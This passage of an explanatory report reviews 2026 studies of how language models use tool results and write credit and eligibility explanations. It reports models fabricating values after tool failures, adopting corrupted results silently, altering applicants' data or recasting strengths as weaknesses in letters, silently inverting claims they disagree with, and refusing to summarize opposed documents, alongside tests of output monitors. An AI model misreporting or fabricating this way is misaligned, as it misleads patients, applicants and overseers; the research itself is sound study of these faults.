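The results for code seem to contradict the calculator study. Gpt-oss-120b adopted 8% of the calculator's errors in school arithmetic but 58% of the wrong code results. The figures were 4% and 55% for gpt-oss-20b, and 3% and 20% for Gemma 4 31B. Yang and colleagues' test used harder calculations, and models adopted fewer errors in addition than in logarithms and powers. How often the tool was wrong probably matters as much. The calculator was wrong on 15% of calls, so a model that repeated a call usually got the right answer. Yang and colleagues corrupted the output every time the code ran, so rerunning it produced another wrong answer.

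How a wrong number is delivered also affects whether models adopt it. When Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong outputs in the user's message instead of through a tool call, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models also had no tool to call in the user-message condition, so delivery may not explain the whole drop. Still, they could evidently reject the numbers, and often didn't when a tool returned them.

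Many models detected that something was wrong. In runs where it adopted a wrong code result, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. But across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained an adopted error included a warning to the user, or 1.5% without Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned users unusually often. A doctor who saw only the final advice would miss the doubt, so the audit record should also keep the model's reasoning if the supplier makes it available.

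Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models. The figures below show how many wrong results the models adopted, with accuracy on correct results in brackets.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100%) |
| Verify conflicting results with more calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
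| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results most for search and summaries, but it also made them reject some correct results. The instruction to verify barely reduced accuracy, but models given it still accepted 70% of the wrong search results.

Labels on the results helped even less. When the search tool marked its wrong results as low-reliability and the prompt told the models to take this into account, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high" label, it was 74.9%. A hospital could attach a similar label to a score that performs poorly in some group of patients, but on this evidence it couldn't count on the model to discount the score much.

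Further training achieved little. The best result came from training Qwen3-30B on pairs of answers in which the preferred one resisted the error, which reduced adoption by 4.7 percentage points but also lowered accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points. The models do seem to have the information needed to detect corrupted results, since a simple classifier using the internal activations of three models could distinguish correct code results from corrupted ones almost perfectly. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with corruption, adoption generally fell, but accuracy improved only in some cases, and a strong push made the models worse on correct results.

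### Checking against the same source

A model that checks a result can still adopt an error if the check is also wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for studying this. In one task, an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) has to find the store with the highest revenue. The true answer is Store B, with $450,000. The tool reads the table correctly, but a program changes its output to "Store A, $450,000" before it reaches the agent. The table stays intact, so the agent can find the error by looking at the rows, but not by asking whether $450,000 is a plausible amount.

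Agents using GPT models in three software frameworks solved 92% to 99% of 118 such tasks when the tool returned correct results. Their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when it didn't. The drop varied by model. On 34 numerical tasks in one framework, success fell from 100% to 32% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 100% to 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking, using Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt with a corrupted result succeeded on 89% of tasks. A second attempt, with no mention of the first or of checking, succeeded on 100%. When the second attempt included the first answer and an instruction to verify it, the rate was 90%, and with a long checklist of things to verify it was 97%. The scoring program may have underrated the instruction to verify, because on 20 of the tasks human annotators rated it equal to the plain second attempt. Even so, the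 instructions had no clear advantage over trying again.

In that test, the program corrupted only the first relevant result, so the second attempt usually returned an uncorrupted one. In another test, it corrupted each relevant result with a probability between 25% and 100%. Among 1,572 runs of this kind, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer, mostly after checking where the right answer wasn't available. In 78 of these, every check also returned corrupted evidence. The other 23 each included at least one clean check, but the scoring program found the right answer in the clean evidence of only one run.

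A smaller experiment confirms that the agents' accuracy depends heavily on the evidence. The agents first received corrupted results on 24 tasks from three public tables, then tried the tasks again. The researchers ran this second attempt twice for each task. With clean evidence, agents that started afresh were right 48 out of 48 times, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the evidence was still fully corrupted, neither group was ever right.

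A risk-score program with a bug is like the tool that is wrong every time. It returns the same wrong score however often the model calls it, and the extra calls make the record look more thorough than it is. A useful check has to compute the score independently, for example with a second program that another team wrote from the published formula. If the inputs are in doubt, someone has to check them against the notes.

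### Ignoring a correct result

Relying on a tool too little is also a fault. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that use a scanning program to look for security flaws in code, uses two terms from research on people and machines. *Misuse* is relying on an aid too much, and *disuse* is relying on it too little, often after false alarms. Reliance is appropriate when it matches how reliable the aid is.

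Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found a good deal of disuse in small open models trained to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. In one example, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18 based on its own reasoning. The researchers used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning. For every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result.

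These shares cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the models ignored their tools overall. The models had also written the code themselves, and code that runs properly can still solve the wrong problem. That reason to doubt the output doesn't apply to a fixed tool.

The proposed remedy uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Take the highest probability at each of the *n* tokens in the code, multiply them together and take the *n*th root:

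confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system instructs the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it instructs the model to use the result to reconsider its reasoning. Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer could apply the same idea to the input values in a tool call, where low confidence might indicate that the model extracted a value incorrectly. This wouldn't reveal a bug in the tool, because a model can be confident in correct inputs to a faulty program.

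Tools also affect how confident a model claims to be. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On a set of factual questions, its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without a tool to 95% after it was trained to use web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after the model was trained to use code. The researchers' explanation is that search results are noisy but look like evidence, while running code gives definite feedback.

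Confidence of 89% in wrong answers is still far too high, and a risk score may not reduce overconfidence even that much. Code can crash or return an absurd number, which alerts the model that its reasoning has failed, but a risk calculator returns a plausible-looking number for any inputs in the permitted range.

Xuan and colleagues also trained models to state their confidence more accurately. If *q* is the stated confidence, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 + *a*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) and a wrong one lost *bq*², where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The model therefore scored best when it was confident only in its correct answers, and even the least confident correct answer scored higher than any wrong one. This training reduced calibration error by up to 68% compared with other methods, with similar accuracy.

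### Tools that return nothing usable

When a tool gives no answer because a server is down or a record is missing, the model should say so. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with 1,024 invented requests, such as one for a patient's latest haemoglobin value. The system forced the model to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 requests for information that the tool was designed to supply.

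The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as a privacy policy that didn't exist. With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. The rate depended mostly on what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message (server failure or timeout) | 0.0% |
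| "OK", with the response cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the field that holds the value | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "OK", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| "OK", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model always passed on errors that the tool reported, but when the tool reported success despite a failure, the model had to infer the failure and often didn't. The worst results probably overstate the danger, because they count replies such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" as fabrications, and few people would believe those. Another language model graded the replies, and the researchers compared its grades with a person's on only 30 of them.

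The prompts that developers supply with agent frameworks don't reliably prevent dishonest replies. Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used frameworks and found that none includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these, CrewAI, 24.7% of replies were dishonest.

A short addition to the prompt reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. It required the model to begin its reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and listed the kinds of result that count as failures. A plain instruction to verify the result, added to the same prompt, reduced dishonest replies only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. Ordinary software can also check the status line. When it read FAILED, the rest of the reply was honest in more than 99% of cases, and when the model left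 it out, nearly half of the replies contained a fabrication. However, every result in this benchmark was unusable, so these figures don't show how often a model would write FAILED when the result was usable.

Incomplete data is harder to deal with. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a test of four models on 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

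Of all runs, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the data was partial, the share was 38.3%. When the system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure, but 15.3% ended in a fabrication. A clear error message was less of a safeguard than in Sethi and colleagues' test, probably because the longer tasks gave the agents other material to build an answer from.

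Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. This suggests that fabrication is not a last resort after repeated failures. When the data was partial or garbled, agents repeated the call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs. They usually took the first result as valid and built on it.

Kaynar and colleagues tried several remedies:

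- An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data it made no improvement (38% before, 40% after), since an agent that hasn't noticed the gap has nothing to report.
- A monitor, which combined a stronger model with ordinary code, checked whether the values in the answer appeared in any tool's output and recalculated totals. It reduced fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only to 32.1%.
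- Letting the agents reason before acting also helped. Without this step, fabrication rose to 25.6%.

Partial data is hard for the monitor to catch because an answer based on half a table still agrees with the tool's output. The same would happen if a hospital's system sent the score program a list of diagnoses cut off before "diabetes" and "high blood pressure". The program would return 3 for the woman of 76, the model would report 3, and every check against the tool's output would pass.

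It would be better to fix this in the tool. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place but changed what the agent received. When the agent received misleading partial data, 35.2% of runs ended in fabrication and 42.0% in a correct answer. When it received a plain message that the data was unavailable, the figures were 16.0% and 60.5%, because more agents found the data elsewhere. A score program should therefore return an error when an input is missing, instead of treating it as a "no".

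### A score that the model disagrees with

A risk score differs from both a sum and a stored energy because the model may be unable to recompute it but still able to estimate the patient's risk from the notes. That estimate could be wrong, or it could reflect something the score leaves out, as in Meehl's case of the broken leg. A direct test would give the model a validated clinical or credit score, sometimes altered, that conflicts with its own assessment of the case. The test would count how often the model follows the score, departs from it openly or departs from it silently. Few such tests seem to exist, so most claims about how models use clinical and credit scores are inferred from experiments with calculators, searches and databases.

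*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) is a closely related pilot audit of agents that interpret medical images and receive false findings. However, a finding is a claim about one image, and an agent may be able to check it by looking at the image again, while a risk score summarises what happened to many earlier patients.

The closest test of how a model uses a score is *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), which examines a system that looks for illegal cryptocurrency transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, and a language model reads the score and the evidence and gives a verdict. In the experiment, the model received each of 76 sets of evidence twice, once with a score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. Some sets came in matched pairs, one legal and one illegal, that differed only in the decisive facts. Llama 3.1 8B, the system's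 usual model, followed the score in nearly every case.

The model followed the detector's score partly because the system's prompt told it to match its verdict to a risk level derived from that score. The detector was also fairly good, with a c-statistic of 0.87, so following it was not unreasonable in itself. But a reviewer might assume the model had weighed the evidence, when its verdict added almost nothing to the score.

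The verdict also had little effect on the outcome. In the full system, a fixed check rejected almost every warning the model raised, letting through 32 out of 600 with Llama and none with Qwen. Another fixed rule decided the remaining cases. Testing the model alone would have made its deference look very important, so finding out what decides a case requires testing the whole system.

In practice, a score will often conflict with a person's opinion too, for example when the notes contain a cardiologist's view that the patient is at low risk. For *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models in 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust an algorithm and a human expert with each of 27 tasks. All eight gave the experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

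The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so ideally the models would have chosen it half the time. They chose it in about 70% of trials on student performance and on reoffending. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. The models said they trusted experts more, but they more often bet on algorithms, sometimes even when the algorithm had done much worse.

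Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of this pattern disappeared. The average ratings were close to neutral, and only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, which favoured algorithms. However, all six models rated algorithms higher more often than lower. The newer models also bet better, usually picking the better predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

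The models in these experiments were given each predictor's track record and a description of a few words. A hospital's model seldom gets a track record along with a score. The experiments still give a hospital two reasons for caution. It can't learn by asking a model how the model will treat a score, and a test result from one generation of models may be wrong, or even reversed, for the next.

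## Comparisons of written explanations with tool outputs

A language model can report a tool's result correctly but give the wrong reasons for it. If the tool is a points table, anyone can check the reasons by reading the table. Many credit tools are too complicated for that, so researchers have proposed having ordinary software produce an attribution of the decision to its inputs, which a language model then turns into a letter the applicant can understand. Anyone who has both the letter and the attribution can compare them line by line.

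SHAP, the commonest attribution method, starts from the tool's average score. It switches the inputs to the applicant's own values one at a time and records how far each switch moves the score. The movement can depend on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order (six orders for three inputs). The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant and the average:

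applicant's score = average score + sum of the attributions

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's tool refuses a woman a loan, and SHAP produces the attributions below. Positive numbers push towards refusal.

| Input | Her value | Attribution | Role in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) | 46% | +0.80 | Main reason for refusal |
| Missed payments | 1 | +0.50 | Reason for refusal |
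| Savings | Unknown | −0.30 | Reason for refusal |

The letter tells her that the bank refused mainly because her debt ratio is 46%, and also because she missed a payment and the bank has no record of her savings. Three measures compare it with the attribution:

- *Value accuracy* is the share of stated values that match her data. All three do.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of inputs that the letter describes as pushing in the right direction. Here it is two out of three, because the unknown savings counted in her favour.
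- *Rank accuracy* is the share of inputs in the right place when ordered by size, ignoring the sign. All three are.

Every fact in this letter is true, so an employee who checked it against the application would find no errors. But the applicant might now send the bank her savings statements, which could raise her score if the tool treats small savings as worse than unknown savings.

Swapping two reasons puts both in the wrong place, which would reduce the letter's rank accuracy from three out of three to one out of three. Value and sign accuracy do not count omissions. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would score 100% on both, so researchers often check separately whether the main reasons appear.

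### Letters to refused applicants

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied these measures to letters written by five language models. They used data on loan applicants in 1970s Germany, employees in Saudi Arabia, school students in Portugal and law students in the United States. For each group, they trained a prediction tool and picked 100 people the tool rated badly. They linked each bad rating to a decision, such as refusing a loan or assigning remedial classes.

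For each letter, the language model received the person's data, the three largest attributions with their signs, and an explanation of what the signs meant. Another model extracted the claims from each letter without seeing the attributions, and the researchers compared these claims with the attributions. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

| Model | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right |
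|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Every model got at least 90% of the values right on every dataset. Signs were much harder for the small models, and in 86% of all sign errors, the model presented a favourable input as a reason for the refusal, as in the loan letter above. In the German data, no or unknown savings, no current account and a "critical" credit history all counted in the applicant's favour, although they sound unfavourable. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

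Even in the best result, 1.4% of signs are wrong. If each letter gives three reasons, between 1.4% and 4.2% of letters contain a reversed reason, depending on whether the errors fall in the same letters. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, since none of these five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty letters behind the differences between social groups and found two mechanisms. In the first, the model replaced the tool's output with its own prior expectation. The tool calculated that one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. The model reasoned that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is a sensible belief about employees in general.

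GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The error didn't depend on sex, but it affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. The same happened with age, where the researchers could confirm the cause. Relabelling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their letters, so the model was reacting to work experience, not age.

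In the other mechanism, the model misrepresented the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the students, the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing. The tool still assigned them remedial classes, because the researchers had set its threshold at a 10% risk of failure. Both Mistral models then described strengths as weaknesses, for example by telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini went further and changed some Saudi employees' data in its letters, telling people with outside job offers that they had few.

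A lender that needs reasons for refusal could prevent some of these inventions by giving the model the inputs that counted against the applicant, instead of the three largest attributions, which may contain no such reason. If none of the main inputs counted against the applicant, a fixed paragraph about the threshold would be more accurate than a reason the model invented.

Removing sensitive information from the prompt doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o mini replaced the job-offer data in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the employees' sex, age and health, and in 20 when it didn't. The two most expensive models showed no differences in accuracy between social groups, mainly because they made so few errors. This result is little help to an institution that runs a small model on its own computers to protect people's data.

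### Copying a ranking and inventing one

Language models copy attributions almost perfectly, so the difficulty lies in turning them into prose. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two credit tools on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. One was a logistic regression and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the ranked inputs for 500 loans and asked for the same ranking back. Across 3,000 answers, the only mistake was a reference to missed payments in the past two months instead of two years.

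Geng and colleagues call this role "translator", but the models only had to return a list of names, with no sentences or directions. The test therefore couldn't detect the most common error in Van den Bulck and colleagues' letters.

The same models did badly when they had to explain predictions without being given a ranking of the inputs. They saw the applicant's 24 inputs, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan, and had to name the four inputs that mattered most. Choosing four inputs at random would identify an average of 17% of the correct ones (4 ÷ 24).

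| Tool | Matches without examples | Matches with two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6% to 20% | 18% to 52% |
| XGBoost | 10% to 23% | 20% to 38% |

Some of these results are worse than guessing, which suggests that the models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. A lender that asks a model to explain a score without giving it the tool's attribution will therefore get a plausible list of factors that has little connection to that attribution.

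Small models also explain their own predictions poorly. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They then asked each model whether each input had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with SHAP values for the model's own predictions. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers suspect that the models judged inputs by their names, rating "cash" as positive and "liabilities" as negative.

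### Checking a letter before it goes out

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) followed the usual advice for keeping a model to the facts. Their credit tool was an ensemble of five models trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They gave the most important inputs, with their signs, to phi-2, a language model with only 2.7 billion parameters. They told it to describe how those inputs changed the risk and used settings that produce the same text every time.

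One audited explanation concerned a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The tool estimated a 94% risk of default, and the explanation attributed this to the applicant's age, income, housing and plans for the venture. Renting had raised the tool's estimate, but the other three factors had lowered it. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor, and included age, which wasn't among the factors in the prompt.

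One case written by a tiny model can't show how often this happens, as Pratama and Tseng point out. It does show that careful instructions are not a guarantee. They recommend three automatic checks:

- Every factor in the text appeared in the prompt.
- Each factor has the right direction.
- The text mentions the most important factor.

If a text fails the checks, the lender sends one that ordinary code generates from a template. The checks would have stopped this explanation, although software still has to identify a text's claims before it can check them.

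He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a loop that corrects drafts instead of discarding them. A language model extracts the value, sign and rank of each input from a draft, and ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table. The model that writes the drafts then gets a list of errors, such as a wrong sign for savings, and revises the draft. They deliberately started with the worst of four sets of drafts, which contained 100 drafts about subjects such as credit, diabetes and school exams.

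With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of drafts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Telling the writer exactly how to fix each error left 8 or 9 faulty texts, but the researchers judged this about as effective as naming the error. They had read the remaining texts and found that the extraction step had misread some good ones. When a text describes one factor as "slight" and the next as "minor", even a careful reader can't be sure of their order.

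Adding a critic that looked only at style undid most of the improvement, leaving 28 faulty texts in one design and 25 in another. It sometimes suggested moving a factor to improve the flow, or reversing a factor's direction to fit common sense. In one student case, for example, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of success, which an editor who knew nothing of the SHAP table would naturally take for a mistake.

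The same kind of extraction both guided the revisions and produced the count of 3, so the count would leave out any error that this extraction consistently missed. He and Martens relied on earlier tests in which this kind of extraction had raised false alarms but missed no errors. A lender should still have people read a sample of the approved letters.

### Reframing a correct result

A letter can mislead by reframing the result even when every value, sign and rank is right. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that when the prompt included race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that race or gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. Because the letters were limited to 250 words, these assurances left less room for explanation. Letters to non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important inputs when the prompt gave their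 race and 28.0% when it didn't.

The tone changed too. The researchers counted positive and negative words and calculated

tone = (positive − negative) ÷ (positive + negative)

GPT-4.1's letters averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. When the researchers labelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else, the average for the girls' letters fell to 0.36.

Models may also reframe a result because they disagree with it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which models would be inclined to accept in one document and oppose in the other. They asked 22 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, to summarize the documents, and sorted the summaries into eight behaviours. The examples below apply these behaviours to a case where a tool has given the 76-year-old woman a score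 of 5.

| Behaviour | What a model might write about the score |
|---|---|
| Faithful report | Her score is 5. |
| Faithful report with a separate disclaimer | Her score is 5. Separately, I think this overstates her risk. |
| Hedging | The tool claims that her score is 5. |
| Loaded label | The tool returned a dubious 5. |
| Added correction | Her score is 5. However, her real risk is low. |
| Reinterpretation | In this hypothetical case, the score is 5. |
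| Refusal | I can't report this result. |
| Silent inversion | Her score is low. |

Zahraei and colleagues accept only the first two behaviours. Their main measure is the share of acceptable summaries for agreeable documents minus the share for opposed ones. This gap was positive for every model. It ranged from 3.8 percentage points for a small model without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarized only 66.7% of the opposed documents acceptably. Asking a model to reason before writing often widened the gap. For Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

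An average gap hides the difference between refusing to summarize a document and silently inverting its claim. This matters a great deal to a reviewer, who may find a refusal annoying but is unlikely to mistake it for the document's claim. On unsafe or socially sensitive topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the opposed documents and silently inverted 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently inverted 46.9% after training on people's preferences between answers, up from 6.2% before that stage.

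An instruction to report documents faithfully helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. Gemma 3 12B had often repeated a claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by forbidding added opinions, and the model's share of acceptable summaries on the most sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. A hospital that wants to know when its model's assessment differs from a score should therefore provide a place to record the difference, such as a separate field in the record. Retraining was more effective. When the researchers rewarded one model for faithful summaries of opposed documents, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

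The documents often contained false health claims or social prejudice, which safety training teaches models to resist and which rarely appear in risk scores or tax bills. When 19 of the open models gave one-sentence answers to a question about each document, the average gap was 30.6 points on the sensitive topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on matters of opinion. The figure for facts and mathematics is probably the best guide to how models would treat a tool's output, but Zahraei and colleagues tested documents rather than tools.

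### True reasons that don't help

Refused applicants usually want to know what they could change. In the loan example, suppose the tool adds up the three contributions and refuses anyone with a total above 0.40. The woman's total is 0.80 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 1.00. Both reasons in the letter, her debt ratio and the missed payment, were true. If she proves that the missed payment was a clerical error, her total falls to 0.50 and the bank refuses her again. If she brings her debt ratio down to the average instead, her total falls to 0.20 and she gets the loan.

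Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in tools that apply rules. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma 4 12B explained only that the assets were too high, and cited the right regulation. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused because of the home.

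Arunkumar V says that an explanation gives *recourse* if the applicant could reverse the decision by changing the facts it cites, without asking for something different. Each independent reason for refusal is a set of facts, and an explanation gives recourse exactly when it cites at least one fact from every set that the applicant could change. The family's assets and home are independent reasons for refusal, so an explanation that cites only the assets does not give recourse.

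The study covered seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. In six of them, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, citing a single correct one almost never gave recourse. Arunkumar V then had 20 models explain such refusals:

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |
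| Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |

The problem persists in these recent models, though it now mainly affects smaller models and complicated cases. Even the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true barely helped identify the bad explanations. Arunkumar V asked three language models to rate each explanation and evaluated the ratings with the c-statistic, on which guessing scores 0.5. Ratings of whether the reasons were correct scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, but only 0.67 for the weakest of the three models. Value, sign and rank accuracy have the same limitation as the correctness ratings, because they also test only whether what the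 letter states is true.

Telling three small models to explain what the person should change didn't help. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. When the researcher gave the three small models a complete list of reasons calculated from the rules, they averaged 95%. A tool for deciding eligibility should therefore return every reason for a refusal, not just the first one it finds.

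Recourse is also a lenient standard, since it only requires that *some* change to the cited facts would work. Arunkumar V ran the rules again with the exact changes that the three small models recommended. The applicant succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the explanations gave recourse. For many applicants, no advice could have worked, because they would have had to change something like their citizenship.

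### When the attribution misdescribes the tool

A letter can be wrong about the tool because it misreports the attribution or because the attribution itself misdescribes the tool. Value, sign and rank accuracy detect only the first kind of error. He and Martens' loop, for example, treats the SHAP table as correct, so it would preserve any error in the table.

Pratama and Tseng's credit tool shows how an attribution can mislead. They explained it with SHAP and LIME, another common method, which fits a simple formula to the tool's behaviour around one case. The two methods had eight of their ten most important inputs in common but ranked them differently. LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owns a home, came eleventh in SHAP. A letter based on one method would score poorly on rank accuracy against the other, even if the language model made no mistakes.

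SHAP also ranked earlier defaults sixteenth out of seventeen inputs. Pratama and Tseng explain that the lender had already used applicants' credit history to assign each loan a grade from A to G, and that the tool relied heavily on the grade. A letter based on SHAP would mention the grade and leave out the defaults. It would describe the tool's calculation correctly but mislead an applicant whose defaults had caused the bad grade.

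A points table avoids disagreements between attribution methods, because its contributions are part of the calculation. The woman of 76 gets the same points for each risk factor in whatever order someone adds them, so there is nothing to average or estimate. The same is true of the logistic regression in Geng and colleagues' study:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the risk of default, each *x* is an input and each *b* is a fixed weight. Each input contributes its weight times its value, and Geng and colleagues describe this breakdown as complete and exact.

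A points table still can't show what happened before the inputs reached it. A scorecard that gives points for a loan grade hides the earlier defaults just as much as Pratama and Tseng's tool did.

Even an exact contribution depends on whom the patient is compared with. The table gives the woman 1 point for her sex, compared with a man. SHAP compares her with the average patient, so if 60% of patients are women, her sex contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points. Both numbers are right, but a letter has to state which comparison it uses.

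### What "faithful" should mean

Researchers agree that a faithful explanation accurately represents what a tool does, but they measure this in conflicting ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines eight criteria and sorts them into three groups. The housing case shows how these groups can conflict. In this example, a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the hypothetical explanation cites only the family's assets.

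| Family of criteria | Question | Result for the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Does removing the cited facts change the result? | No. The home still rules the family out, so the change is 1 − 1 = 0, and the explanation fails. |
| Retained support | Do the cited facts alone preserve the result? | Yes. The assets alone lead to refusal, so the explanation passes. |
| Correspondence | Do the attributions predict how the result changes? | Only partly. Compared with a family that qualifies, SHAP gives each fact 0.5, but removing one changes nothing and removing both changes the result by 1. |

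Shanklin and colleagues prove that criteria from different families can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A developer who chooses the criterion can therefore influence which explanation ranks higher.

Some researchers have concluded that such measures are too unreliable for practical use, or that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal for some kinds of model. Another possible view is that an explanation is faithful only if the tool actually uses the cited facts in its internal calculation, which nobody can establish just by changing inputs and watching the score. Shanklin and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the criteria share one idea of accuracy but fill in details it leaves open: what the explanation claims, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. Those choices need to be justified by how people will use the explanation.

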